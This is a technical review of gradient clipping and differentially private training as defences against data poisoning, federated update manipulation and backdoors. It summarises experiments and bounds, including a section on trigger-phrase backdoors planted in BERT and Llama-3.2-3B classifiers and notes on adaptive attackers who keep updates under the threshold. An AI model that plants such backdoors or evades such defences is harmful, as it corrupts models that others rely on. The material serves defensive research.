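# Gradient clipping as a defence against poisoned and adversarial data, and its cost in accuracy

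## What gradient clipping does and which attacks it is meant to stop

Gradient clipping caps how far any one gradient can move a neural network during training. Engineers adopted it in the early 2010s to keep training stable, and from 2016 it became a standard part of methods that protect the privacy of the people whose data a model learns from. Since 2019 researchers have also studied it as a defence against attackers who tamper with training data, or with the updates that participants send when many devices train one model together. The idea is that an attacker who controls a few contributions cannot do much harm if no contribution can move the model far. Researchers disagree about how well this works in practice. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, says that clipping and differential privacy could mitigate tampered updates "to some extent",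 but that they usually reduce accuracy and do not stop such attacks completely.

### Gradients and the clipping formula

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters, which the formulas below write together as θ. A loss function measures how far the network's output on a training example is from the right answer. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats this many times. Computing the gradient over an entire dataset at every step would be slow. In mini-batch stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method, each step draws a random batch of n examples and averages their gradients:

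θ ← θ − η · (1/n) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i, and η is the learning rate, which scales the step. The rule does not limit the length of gᵢ, so an example whose gradient is nine times as long as another's contributes nine times as much to the step.

Clipping adds a limit. For a threshold C,

clip(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

where ‖g‖ is the length of g, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With C = 1, a gradient of length 0.5 goes through unchanged and a gradient of length 9 comes out with length 1. The direction stays the same in both cases.

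### From exploding gradients to private training

The formula comes from work on recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and apply the same weights at each step. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) examines why the gradients of these networks sometimes explode. The influence of an early element on a late error depends on a product of matrices, one for each step in between, and that product can grow exponentially, as a long product of numbers above 1 does. A single very large step can then move the parameters far from the region where training was making progress. The paper describes the loss as a wide valley with a steep wall. An unclipped step taken at the wall carries the parameters across the valley, but clipping shortens the step so that they stay nearby, on smooth ground.

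They rescaled the gradient to a fixed length whenever it was at least that long. Mikolov had earlier capped each entry of the gradient separately, which can change its direction; rescaling the whole vector guarantees that the step still heads downhill for the current batch. On Nottingham, a music-prediction dataset, clipping lowered the loss from 3.67 to 3.21 on training data and from 3.80 to 3.48 on test data. They suggested choosing the threshold by looking at the average gradient length over many updates, and found training not very sensitive to the exact value. The long gradients came from the network itself, not from an attacker.

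Pascanu and colleagues clipped the gradient of the whole batch, a method called batch clipping. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) still describes it as the usual practice.

Per-example clipping came out of privacy research, where the aim is to limit what a trained model can reveal about any one person's data. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide to private training, Song and colleagues added noise to SGD without clipping in 2013. They could omit clipping because they worked on linear classification, where the loss keeps each example's influence within a known bound. Deep networks have no such bound, so in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), Abadi, McMahan and colleagues imposed one by clipping each example's gradient before averaging. They noted that in ordinary training it is usually enough to clip after averaging.

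Client-update clipping followed a year later, for federated learning, in which a server sends the current model to a selection of devices, or clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back the change in parameters, and the server averages these changes into the shared model. In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) considered phone keyboards, where one user may type many thousands of training examples. Clipping each example's gradient separately would still leave that user with a large combined influence, so they applied the formula to the user's whole update. They also tried a separate threshold for each layer, since updates to different layers can differ greatly in length.

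### Why the place of clipping matters

Suppose a batch has 99 clean examples, each with a gradient of length 1, and one poisoned example (one that an attacker inserted or altered) with a gradient of length 9. If all the gradients point the same way, their sum has length 108, and the poisoned example contributes 9 of that, or 8.3%.

Batch clipping at C = 1 shrinks the average gradient from length 1.08 to 1. Every contribution shrinks by the same factor, so the poisoned gradient still supplies 8.3% of the step. Per-example clipping at C = 1 leaves the clean gradients unchanged and cuts the poisoned one to length 1, which reduces its share of the step to 1%.

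The difference is larger when the poisoned gradient is very long and points the opposite way from the clean ones. At length 900, it outweighs the 99 clean gradients combined, and the average has length 8.01 in the attacker's direction. Batch clipping shortens that step to length 1 but doesn't change its direction. Per-example clipping shortens the poisoned gradient to length 1 before averaging, so the clean gradients outweigh it and the step has length 0.98 in the clean direction.

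Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that when training is spread over many machines, no update rule that only takes a linear combination of the machines' vectors can tolerate even one machine that sends arbitrary values. Clipping each vector to a maximum length C before averaging makes the rule non-linear, and each of the n vectors can then contribute a length of at most C/n to the averaged gradient.

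Under that bound, an attacker with k poisoned examples can still contribute up to kC/n to the average gradient, in any direction they choose. And if the poisoned gradient in the example had started with length 1, per-example clipping would not have changed it. The defence therefore depends largely on poisoned gradients being longer than clean ones, as Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) report in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*.

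Engineers can also clip parts of a batch. When a batch is too large for memory, they process it in pieces and add up the gradients. Nobile and Grohs (2026), in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, note that the usual practice is to clip only after combining the pieces, and found that clipping each piece can improve training with almost no added overhead. They were studying noisy gradients rather than attacks, but the same arithmetic applies to poisoned data. If we split the batch above into ten pieces of ten and clip each piece's average at C = 1, the poison's share is 5%.

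In federated learning, a client controlled by an attacker can skip any clipping the protocol asks of it, so the server has to enforce the limit. This is difficult when the system uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that hides individual updates from the server. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, pointed to range proofs, which let a client prove that its update is within the limit without revealing it, but they considered an efficient version still a research problem.

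### DP-SGD

Much of the evidence on clipping as a defence comes from experiments with differentially private SGD, or DP-SGD, the algorithm of Abadi and colleagues. Each training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a random group of examples, each with the same probability, so that the group has L members on average.
2. Compute the gradient of each example separately.
3. Clip each of these gradients to length C.
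4. Add the clipped gradients together, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum.
5. Divide by L, and move the parameters a small step against the result.

The noise scales with C because, after clipping, one example can change the sum by at most C. Noise of a comparable size makes it hard to tell from the finished model whether that example was used in training. The privacy budget ε expresses the strength of this guarantee, and a smaller ε is stricter. McMahan and colleagues observe that setting C low reduces the noise needed but distorts the average.

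With no noise (σ = 0), DP-SGD reduces to per-example clipping and guarantees no privacy. Many poisoning experiments use little noise. Hong and colleagues varied the clipping threshold and the noise separately, and accepted trivial privacy guarantees because their goal was robustness. Sun and colleagues added only a little noise to clipped client updates and called the result "weak" differential privacy. When a study reports that DP-SGD stopped an attack, the effect may therefore be due to clipping, noise, or both.

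### The attacks

Poisoning happens during training. In an *indiscriminate attack*, the attacker tries to lower the model's overall accuracy. The attacker controls some of the training examples and often their labels. The crudest method, label flipping, attaches wrong labels to ordinary examples. NIST describes an early case in which researchers filled spam training messages with words typical of legitimate mail, which made the spam filter block legitimate mail too. Operators can usually detect this damage because it lowers the accuracy figures they already monitor.

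A *targeted attack* barely changes those figures. The attacker wants the model to get a few particular inputs wrong, and again works only through the training data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a survey by Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), describes a speech recogniser that mishears one person's pronunciation of one digit. Targeted attacks are easy for an attacker who can set labels, so most research looks at the clean-label version, in which someone else labels the data and each poisoned example appears to be labelled correctly.

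A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger. In BadNets, the 2017 work that introduced the idea, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. This kind of attacker must control part of the training data and also the input at test time. Some researchers use the word more broadly, for behaviour tied to a group of inputs. Sun and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies certain green cars as birds, which doesn't require anyone to alter the picture of the car.

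Federated learning gives attackers a more direct route than data poisoning, which influences the gradients only through the examples. An attacker who controls a client can write the update itself, as well as choose the client's data and labels. *Manipulated client updates* can serve an indiscriminate, a targeted or a backdoor attack. Averaging dilutes them, so attackers often multiply the malicious update by a large factor. Limiting the length of updates looks promising because this multiplication makes the malicious update long. Goldblum and colleagues note that the attacker also has a weakness, because each client holds only a small slice of the training data and the attacker does not know what the rest looks like.

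An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has altered so that a trained model gets it wrong, often by changes too small for people to notice. The attacker needs control only over that input, though a stronger attacker also knows the model's parameters. Because the attack comes after training, there are no training gradients left to clip, and clipping can help only if it produced a model that is harder to fool.

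Any of these attackers may be *adaptive*, meaning that they know the defence and its threshold and plan around them. Sun and colleagues assume an adaptive attacker. Such an attacker would never send an update longer than the threshold, so Sun and colleagues treat the server's rejecting long updates and clipping them as equivalent.

### How experiments score a defence

A defence has to stop the attack and leave the model useful, and experimenters measure the two separately. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a widely used test suite, defines *clean accuracy* as accuracy on untampered inputs, *attack success rate* as the share of poisoned test inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class, and *robust accuracy* as the share that it still assigns to their original class. Attack success rate and robust accuracy need not add up to 100%, because the model can assign a poisoned input to a third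 class. *Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing defences, scores DP-SGD by attack success rate and test accuracy.

Attack success rate makes little sense for an indiscriminate attack, which has no chosen output. Hong and colleagues use the *relative accuracy drop* instead:

relative accuracy drop = (clean model's accuracy − poisoned model's accuracy) / clean model's accuracy

A fall in accuracy from 90% to 81% is a relative drop of 0.10. If the clean model used for comparison was also trained with clipping, this figure leaves out any accuracy lost to the clipping itself. The criterion for targeted attacks favours the attacker, because an attack counts as successful if the model misclassifies the target after any pass through the data during retraining, provided the relative accuracy drop stays below 0.05.

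Reporting clean accuracy as a single overall figure can also conceal losses on particular kinds of input, and *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) criticises the practice for this reason. In a test set with ten classes of equal size, a defence that lowers accuracy on one class by 20 percentage points lowers the overall figure by only 2.

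## The case that clipping is a general defence against poisoning

Most defences against poisoning try to find and remove poisoned examples. They have to guess what those examples look like, and attackers can craft ones that don't fit the guess. Hong and colleagues describe RONI, a defence that assumes a poisoned example always lowers accuracy. It stopped some indiscriminate attacks but failed against targeted ones, which hardly affect accuracy. A later version, tRONI, checks whether the model misclassifies the attacker's chosen inputs, but the defender has to know those inputs in advance.

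The argument for clipping is that an attacker who can only tamper with data can change the model's parameters only through the gradients that the data produces. This applies to flipped labels, faint changes to an image and trigger phrases in a review. Capping every gradient therefore limits all of these attacks at once, and engineers don't have to identify the poison or even suspect that there is any. Hong and colleagues call this kind of defence "attack-agnostic". Mistakes also do less harm than with filtering, because an innocent example with an unusually long gradient is given less weight rather than removed.

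Clipping also takes away an attacker's usual way of using fewer poisoned examples. In a simple linear model, an attacker who doubles the error on each poisoned example needs only half as many. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) points out that clipping breaks this relationship, and reports that many poisoning attacks "perform significantly worse in the presence of clipping".

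### How far a poisoned batch can move the model

The cap gives an exact limit for a single training step. Suppose an attacker replaces k of the B examples in a batch. After clipping, every gradient has length at most C, so swapping one example for another changes the sum of the gradients by at most 2C. The worst case is a clean gradient of full length giving way to a poisoned one that points in exactly the opposite direction. With k swaps the sum changes by at most 2kC and the average by at most 2kC/B. Multiplying by the learning rate η gives the largest possible change in the parameters:

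‖θ_poisoned − θ_clean‖ ≤ 2ηkC/B

With a learning rate of η = 0.1, a clipping threshold of C = 1 and a batch size of B = 100, one replaced example can shift the parameters by at most 0.002 in one step, whatever the attacker puts in it.

This holds for one step from the same starting point. After that step, the poisoned run and the clean run have different parameters, so even examples the attacker never altered produce different gradients in the two runs. Those differences can amplify the attacker's small initial effect.

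Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, worked out how fast such a gap can grow. They wanted to know how strongly a trained model depends on any single training example, and they assumed that gradients have a maximum length, which clipping guarantees. Let δ be the distance between the two runs, and let β be the most that a gradient can change per unit of distance. Applied to clipped batches with k replaced examples each, their argument gives:

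new δ ≤ (1 + ηβ) · δ + 2ηkC/B

If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and the steps are small, an unclipped gradient step never pushes two runs further apart. The factor in front of δ is then 1, so the pushes add up to a gap of at most 2ηkCT/B after T steps. A clipped step can push the runs further apart even when the loss is convex. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails* (2024) proves that this doesn't happen in generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, where the loss depends on the parameters only through a weighted sum of the input's features.

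The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so the gap between the runs can compound. Suppose ηβ is 0.01 and each batch of 100 contains one poisoned example. If the effects of the poisoned examples only added up, 1,000 steps could separate the runs by at most 20ηC. Any two clipped runs with the same starting point stay within 2ηCT of each other, because neither can move more than ηC per step. With compounding, the limit passes 2ηCT after about 650 steps, and from then on it is no tighter than if the attacker had written the entire dataset.

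That is a worst case, and the effect in real training may be much smaller. Hardt and colleagues obtained useful limits for non-convex losses by assuming that the steps shrink over time and training doesn't run for too long. But for neural networks, the one-step bound alone doesn't establish that clipping protects the finished model, so the case has to rest on experiments.

### Four numbers and Huber's loss

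A model with a single parameter, θ, shows what clipping can achieve. Let the loss on a data point a be ½(θ − a)², so that the gradient is θ − a. Three clean points have the value 0, and an attacker adds a fourth with the value 4. Ordinary training stops where the gradients sum to zero, at the mean, θ = 1.

If we now clip each gradient at C = 1, the three clean gradients pass through unchanged while θ lies between 0 and 1, because each has length θ. The attacker's gradient, θ − 4, is longer than 1, so clipping changes it to −1. Training stops where the sum of the gradients, 3θ − 1, is zero, which is at θ = 1/3.

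If the attacker submits 400 instead of 4, the mean jumps to 100, but the clipped solution stays at 1/3 because the attacker's gradient is still clipped to −1. Any submission of 4/3 or more gives this same solution. Lowering the threshold C reduces the attacker's influence further. For any C up to 3, the solution is C/3, which approaches 0, the median of the four points, as C shrinks. Batch clipping would not help here, because the average gradient is zero at θ = 1 (or at θ = 100 if the attacker submits 400) with or without it. It can only slow convergence to the same wrong answer.

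Statisticians have used this idea since 1964, when Peter Huber proposed a loss for data with outliers. Writing r for the error θ − a, the Huber loss is

½r² if |r| ≤ C, and C · (|r| − ½C) otherwise.

Huber's loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Its slope is the error r in the quadratic part and plus or minus the clipping threshold C in the linear part, which is exactly the clipped gradient of the squared loss. Per-example clipping of the squared loss is therefore the same as training on Huber's loss.

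The correspondence extends to linear regression with many features, except that each data point gets its own threshold. *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression* (2024) gives this threshold as C/‖x‖, where x is the point's feature vector. This helps the defender because the gradient is the error multiplied by x, and clipping caps that product. The ordinary Huber loss caps only the error, so an attacker can still enlarge the gradient by inflating the features. *Robust Stochastic Optimization via Gradient Quantile Clipping* (2023) reports experiments consistent with this. Corrupted data strongly affected estimators based on Huber's loss, while SGD with a constant clipping threshold was robust on linear regression. However, the clipped SGD converged slowly and sometimes needed careful tuning to avoid diverging.

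Song, Steinke and colleagues (2020), in *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent*, proved more generally that per-example clipping in any convex generalised linear model minimises a well-defined convex loss, whatever the threshold. They warn that this loss can be a badly biased substitute for the original if the threshold is far below the gradients' unclipped length, and that the result applies only to clipping individual gradients, not the batch average.

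For neural networks, Huber's loss is only an analogy. *When Momentum Helps Polyak--Ruppert Averaging* (2026) gives the exact condition under which clipped gradients are still the gradients of some loss. Wherever clipping is active, the gradient must be an eigenvector of the matrix of second derivatives, meaning that multiplying it by that matrix leaves it on the same line. There is no reason to expect a deep network to satisfy this condition, so training one with clipping generally doesn't minimise any loss.

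*SGD with Clipping is Secretly Estimating the Median Gradient* (Schaipp, Garrigos and colleagues, 2024) provides another link between clipping and robust statistics. It introduces a method that tracks the median of the gradients over successive training steps, and shows that several common forms of clipping are special cases of that method. A few extreme values can shift a mean by any amount but barely move a median. Because this median is taken across steps, it explains clipping's resistance to an occasional bad step better than its resistance to poison in every batch.

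### Wrong labels

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) found in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* that clipping largely fails to cope with mislabelled data, although the Huber comparison suggests that it should.

For linear classifiers trained on one example at a time, batch clipping and per-example clipping are the same operation. Clipping is then equivalent to replacing the loss with a Huber-like version that becomes a straight line beyond the threshold. A close variant, which matches ordinary clipping when all feature vectors have the same length, can provably fail. For any threshold, there is a dataset that a straight line separates perfectly, but on which random label flips make the classifier that minimises the Huber-like loss no better than guessing.

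But a loss that grows in a straight line never levels off. A mislabelled example therefore keeps a gradient as large as clipping allows, however badly it fits, just as the attacker's point above still moved the answer from 0 to 1/3. In logistic regression, the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the example's label. The gradient with respect to the model's score has size 1 − p, so a mislabelled example with p = 0.01 has a gradient of size 0.99, close to the maximum of 1.

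Menon and colleagues proposed a variant that clips at a different place, capping the slope of the loss −log p with respect to p, the probability the model gives to the labelled class, at a limit τ. Once p falls below 1/τ, the size of the gradient with respect to the model's score becomes τp(1 − p), which shrinks towards zero as the fit gets worse. With τ = 2 and p = 0.01, it is about 0.02. Examples that the model fits very badly therefore have little effect on training, and they proved that this limits the damage from random label flips.

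They also trained neural networks on data with randomly flipped labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the test accuracies were:

| Chance that a label was flipped | No clipping | Batch clipping | Clipping the slope in p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.4% | 88.3% | 91.6% |
| 20% | 72.4% | 68.7% | 88.6% |
| 40% | 61.4% | 56.7% | 83.6% |
| 60% | 40.6% | 44.2% | 72.2% |

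Batch clipping lowered accuracy at every noise level except the highest. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, it cut accuracy from 66.6% to 28.8% even with clean labels.

This evidence against per-example clipping is weaker than it looks. Batch clipping leaves each example's share of the step unchanged, so there was little reason to expect it to protect the model. Menon and colleagues note that batch clipping isn't equivalent to any simple change of loss, because the scaling of each gradient depends on the other examples in the batch. Their theorem does apply to per-example clipping, but only for linear models on a specially constructed dataset, and they expect real data and non-linear models to suffer less. The theorem still rules out the claim that clipping protects against poisoning on every dataset, because random label flips, which take no skill, defeat it on some data.

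### Do poisoned examples have longer gradients?

Hong and colleagues based the general case for clipping on measurements, and later work usually starts from their 2020 paper. Its premise, which can be tested, is that poisoned gradients should have larger norms than clean ones and point in a different direction.

The researchers made two kinds of poison from FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. For the first, they overlaid pictures of coats on pictures of dresses and kept the label "dress", so that the poison contradicts what the model learns from clean images. For the second, they planted a backdoor by putting a white square in the corner of 1% of the images and labelling them all "coat". During training they recorded the ratio between the lengths of the poisoned and clean gradients, and their cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for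 gradients at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

As predicted, the gradients of the overlaid images were longer than the clean ones and pointed against them. The contrast became clearer as the overlay got stronger, and it was larger when Hong and colleagues re-trained an existing model on the poisoned data. Such a model already fits the clean examples, so their gradients are short, but it has not yet been trained on the poison.

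The white squares produced the same contrast only in the early passes through the data. Most of it had gone by the end of re-training, because the model had learned the square and no longer made errors on it. Clipping therefore restrains a backdoor mainly while the model is still learning it. If clipping only slows that learning, protection may depend on training ending before the model has learned the backdoor.

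Hong and colleagues describe these differences as common to all poisoning attacks. But for most of the published attacks they surveyed, they inferred the differences from how the attack works rather than measuring them. The premise is plausible for attacks that contradict the clean data and is less certain for attacks designed to blend in with it.

### Label flipping and single poisons

Their first test of the defence itself used random label flipping. They trained a linear classifier to tell dresses from coats, with 10,800 clean images and up to 40% as many poisoned ones. At 40%, the relative accuracy drop was 0.028 without clipping and 0.011 with per-example clipping at a threshold of C = 4. Thresholds between 2 and 8 helped, and lower ones did no better than C = 4.

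Without the defence, the model lost less than 3% of its accuracy. Clipping prevented more than half of that loss, but this amounted to less than two percentage points. It also barely changed the difference in gradient length, with poisoned gradients averaging 2.5 times the length of clean ones without clipping and 2.2 times with it. Clipping did not help against a much more damaging attack by Steinhardt and colleagues.

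The results for single poisons are more impressive. Hong and colleagues used a clean-label attack by Shafahi and colleagues, which assumes the attacker knows the model completely. The attacker alters one training example slightly, so that people still see its original class but the model represents it internally much like the target. Training on the altered example then makes the model misclassify the target. Hong and colleagues trained each model on clean data, then re-trained it for 50 passes with the poison mixed in. They chose 100 targets, with up to 100 candidate poisons each, and counted an attack as successful if any one of them worked.

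With clipping alone and no noise, the success rate fell on all three tasks:

- On Purchase-100, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, it fell from 46.58% to 9.33% for a linear model with C = 0.1. The relative accuracy drop stayed below 0.1.
- On FashionMNIST it fell to 1.33% for a small neural network with C = 1, at a relative accuracy drop of 0.04.
- On CIFAR-10 it fell from 50% to 21% for a convolutional network with C = 0.1, at a relative accuracy drop of 0.48.

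The FashionMNIST result is close to what a defender would want. On CIFAR-10, the hardest of the three tasks, the model lost nearly half of its accuracy and about one in five attacks still worked. Adding noise at the same threshold reduced the accuracy loss considerably. A single poisoned example is also the most favourable case for clipping, because each batch of 100 then holds at most one poisoned example and the one-step bound is as tight as it can be.

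### Defending only part of the training

Training a large model from scratch with per-example clipping can be impractical, so Hong and colleagues also asked whether a defender could apply the defence at only one stage. They applied DP-SGD's clipping and noise to the linear model on Purchase-100, either in the original training on clean data or in the re-training on poisoned data. They clipped at a threshold of 4 but also added slight noise (σ = 0.01), so these results don't isolate the effect of clipping.

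| Original training | Re-training with poison | Success with one poison | Success with several poisons | Average number of poisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 46.58% (34 of 73) | 100% | 1.79 |
| Ordinary | Clipping and noise | 17.81% (13 of 73) | 61.64% | 2.47 |
| Clipping and noise | Ordinary | 16.67% (13 of 78) | 100% | 3.47 |

Defending the re-training stage cut the success of single poisons by more than half, as expected from the argument about gradients. Hong and colleagues also compared the gradients for one target, using somewhat more noise, and found that the average ratio of poisoned to clean gradient length fell from 7.46 to 1.14.

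The last row of the table fits that argument less well. In that experiment, the clipping and noise had ended before the poison arrived, so nothing limited the poisoned gradients, yet single poisons succeeded just as rarely. Hong and colleagues looked for an explanation in a toy dataset with two input features. There, private training gave the model higher confidence close to the boundary between the classes, so an attacker would have to move the parameters further to change a prediction. If the same holds for larger models, part of the protection comes from the kind of model that clipped, noisy training produces. This suggests that organisations which publish models for others to build on should train them this way, but the evidence is thin, with only 73 to 78 targets and a single linear model.

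### Clipping without the noise

Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, argued that clipping, not the privacy guarantee, probably explains the gains that Hong and colleagues found with DP-SGD. To check, they trained classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 5s using clipped gradients and no noise. They poisoned the training data by adding five mislabelled copies of a test image.

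They scored each defence by the model's loss on the targeted image:

vulnerability = (defended, poisoned − undefended, clean) / (undefended, poisoned − undefended, clean)

A score of 0 means the defence restored the loss of a clean model, 1 means it made no difference, and anything above 1 means the loss on the image was higher than with no defence. Clipping at C = 0.2 beat ordinary training on 60% of 100 images, with a median score of 0.24, and overall accuracy fell only from 95.7% to 94.7%. But a quarter of the images scored 2.08 or higher. Clipping helped on 50% of images at C = 0.4 and 45% at C = 0.1. At C = 0.05, the median score was 5.67.

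The scores are high partly because the measure compares the defended model with a clean model trained without clipping, so if clipping alone makes the model worse on an image, that counts as vulnerability. For someone who depends on the prediction, this is fair, since it doesn't matter to them whether the attacker or the defence caused the error. The experiment supports the view that clipping itself has a protective effect, but it fails for many individual targets.

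### Backdoors in text classifiers

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, applied the idea to text. They reasoned that a link between an odd phrase and a fixed label is highly unexpected, so learning it should take unusually large changes to a model's parameters. They planted backdoors by adding the words "differential privacy" to the start of some training texts and changing the labels of those texts to a class they chose.

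The experiments covered three datasets: film reviews from IMDb, topic descriptions from DBPedia and short questions from TREC. The attacker poisoned 100 of 25,000 reviews, 500 of 560,000 descriptions or 25 of 5,452 questions. Three models were trained on each dataset: a simple model that combines word vectors, a small convolutional network, and BERT (a pretrained language model with 109 million parameters). The experiments tested clipping and noise separately as well as together, which makes this one of the clearer tests of clipping by itself.

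The table compares a loose threshold, C = 1, with the highest threshold that brought attack success below 5%. To measure attack success, Xu and colleagues subtract the error rate on the same texts without the trigger, so the result can be slightly negative.

| Data and model | Accuracy at C = 1 | Attack success at C = 1 | Lower threshold | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, word vectors | 87.8% | 38.6% | 10⁻⁶ | 82.7% | 1.3% |
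| IMDb, convolutional | 88.1% | 88.2% | 10⁻⁶ | 83.9% | 2.7% |
| IMDb, BERT | 88.2% | 90.7% | 10⁻⁵ | 84.8% | −0.9% |
| DBPedia, word vectors | 98.4% | 90.9% | 10⁻⁶ | 96.5% | 0.4% |
| DBPedia, convolutional | 98.4% | 95.0% | 10⁻⁵ | 98.5% | 0.2% |
| DBPedia, BERT | 95.6% | 75.1% | 10⁻⁵ | 99.2% | −0.2% |
| TREC, word vectors | 86.8% | 98.7% | 10⁻⁷ | 43.9% | 0.0% |
| TREC, convolutional | 91.0% | 98.7% | 10⁻⁷ | 32.4% | 0.0% |
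| TREC, BERT | 95.8% | 100% | none tested | – | – |

On IMDb and DBPedia, clipping alone all but removed the backdoor, for about five points of accuracy at most and sometimes for nothing. These are the best published results for the general case. (The apparent gain for BERT on DBPedia probably reflects an unlucky run at C = 1, since accuracy was already 99.0% at C = 0.1.)

The defence failed on TREC because clipping ruined the model before it stopped the attack. Xu and colleagues suggest that this may be because the texts are short. A TREC question averages 11 words, so a two-word trigger is a large part of it, whereas an IMDb review averages 292.

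The defence often began to work abruptly as the clipping threshold C fell. For the convolutional network on DBPedia, attack success was 98.8% at C = 10⁻⁴ and 0.2% at C = 10⁻⁵, with almost identical accuracy. Thresholds this low probably clip nearly every gradient, including clean ones. If so, the defence works by giving every example about the same weight rather than by trimming a few outliers, and 500 poisoned texts among 560,000 then have very little influence.

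Xu and colleagues also tried a stronger attacker, who uses the model's own gradients to choose the trigger words. The pattern was similar, but the convolutional network on DBPedia needed a threshold of 10⁻⁷, a hundred times lower than before, and accuracy fell to 96.8%. Combining clipping with noise sometimes helped when each was too weak alone. For BERT on DBPedia, attack success was above 99% with either a loose threshold or slight noise alone, but 44.5% with both. The defence also slowed training. With C = 10⁻⁶, the models needed an average of 28.7 passes through the data instead of 8.9.

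*Amulet* extends the result to a newer and much larger language model, Llama-3.2-3B, which has three billion parameters. Amulet's developers adapted the model to classify sentences from film reviews. They inserted a meaningless two-letter trigger into 67 of the 67,349 training sentences and gave those 67 the attacker's label. The attack then succeeded 98.9% of the time. With DP-SGD at ε = 8, success fell to 3.6% and clean accuracy was 94.2%, against 95.8% for an ordinary model trained on clean data. A stricter budget of ε = 1 reduced success to 2.0% and clean accuracy to 90.1%. The protection weakened as the number of poisoned sentences grew. The developers did not test clipping without noise.

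## The case that protection needs a provable guarantee

The experiments described so far show that clipping weakened certain attacks on certain models, but they cannot show that it would weaken an attack nobody has tried. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as an "arms race" in which attackers find ways around the latest defence, researchers build a new one, and an operator who always installs the newest still has no guarantee.

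On this view, a defender should want a proof that covers every attack within a stated limit, such as every possible way of altering ten training examples. Clipping makes such proofs possible because it puts a finite cap on the length of every gradient. Differential privacy adds noise in proportion to that cap, which limits how far an attacker can shift the probabilities of different outcomes. Certified training adds no noise and uses the cap to calculate a range that contains every model the attacker could produce.

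### What differential privacy implies about poisoning

A training algorithm is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in S)

The probabilities come from the randomness in training. The definition protects the person behind a record, because the finished model would have been nearly as likely without that record. It also limits an attacker, because replacing one record with poison cannot change the probability of any outcome by more than a factor of e^ε.

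Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a bound on poisoning. Their attacker knows the whole training set and the algorithm, but not the random noise the algorithm will draw, and can change, add or delete up to k records. They give each trained model a cost, which is lower the closer the model is to what the attacker wants. This cost might be the model's loss on a chosen image, calculated as if the attacker's preferred label were correct. Because training is random, the attacker tries to minimise the expected cost, J.

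Suppose the cost is never negative. The expected value of such a quantity equals the area under its tail probabilities:

J(D) = ∫₀^∞ P(cost > a, training on D) da

Changing one record changes each of these probabilities by at most a factor of e^ε, so it changes the whole area by at most that factor. The attacker's poisoned dataset D′ therefore satisfies J(D′) ≥ e^(−ε) · J(D). Changing k records amounts to k such steps in a row:

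J(D after k changes) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D)

An attacker who wants to divide the expected cost by τ needs e^(−kε) to be no larger than 1/τ. Taking logarithms gives the number of records required:

k ≥ (1/ε) · ln τ

At ε = 1, a tenfold cut requires at least three records (ln 10 ≈ 2.3, rounded up). At ε = 0.1, it requires at least 24. At ε = 8, the looser of the two budgets in *Amulet*'s language-model test, the bound allows a cut of nearly 3,000-fold with just one record.

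The bound weakens exponentially as the attacker adds records. With 67 poisoned records and ε = 1, it allows the attacker to divide the cost by e⁶⁷, or about 10²⁹, so it provides no useful guarantee. Yet in *Amulet*'s test at ε = 1, a backdoor built from 67 poisoned sentences succeeded only 2.0% of the time, which the theorem does not explain.

By the same argument, k poisoned records can multiply an attack's probability of success by at most e^(kε). Suppose a privately trained model would misclassify a certain image in 1% of training runs without an attack. At ε = 1, three poisoned records can raise that to at most 20%, and four to at most 55%. With five, the formula gives 148%, so it no longer rules anything out. The guarantee is therefore most useful against a few poisoned records aimed at an outcome that was already very unlikely.

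### The weaker guarantee of DP-SGD

DP-SGD uses Gaussian noise and satisfies a slightly weaker definition, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. Ma and colleagues extended their theorem to this case, but only for costs that cannot exceed some maximum M. Without a maximum, an outcome with probability δ could carry an unlimited share of the expected cost. Their bound becomes:

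J(D after k changes) ≥ e^(−kε) · (J(D) + r) − r, where r = Mδ/(e^ε − 1)

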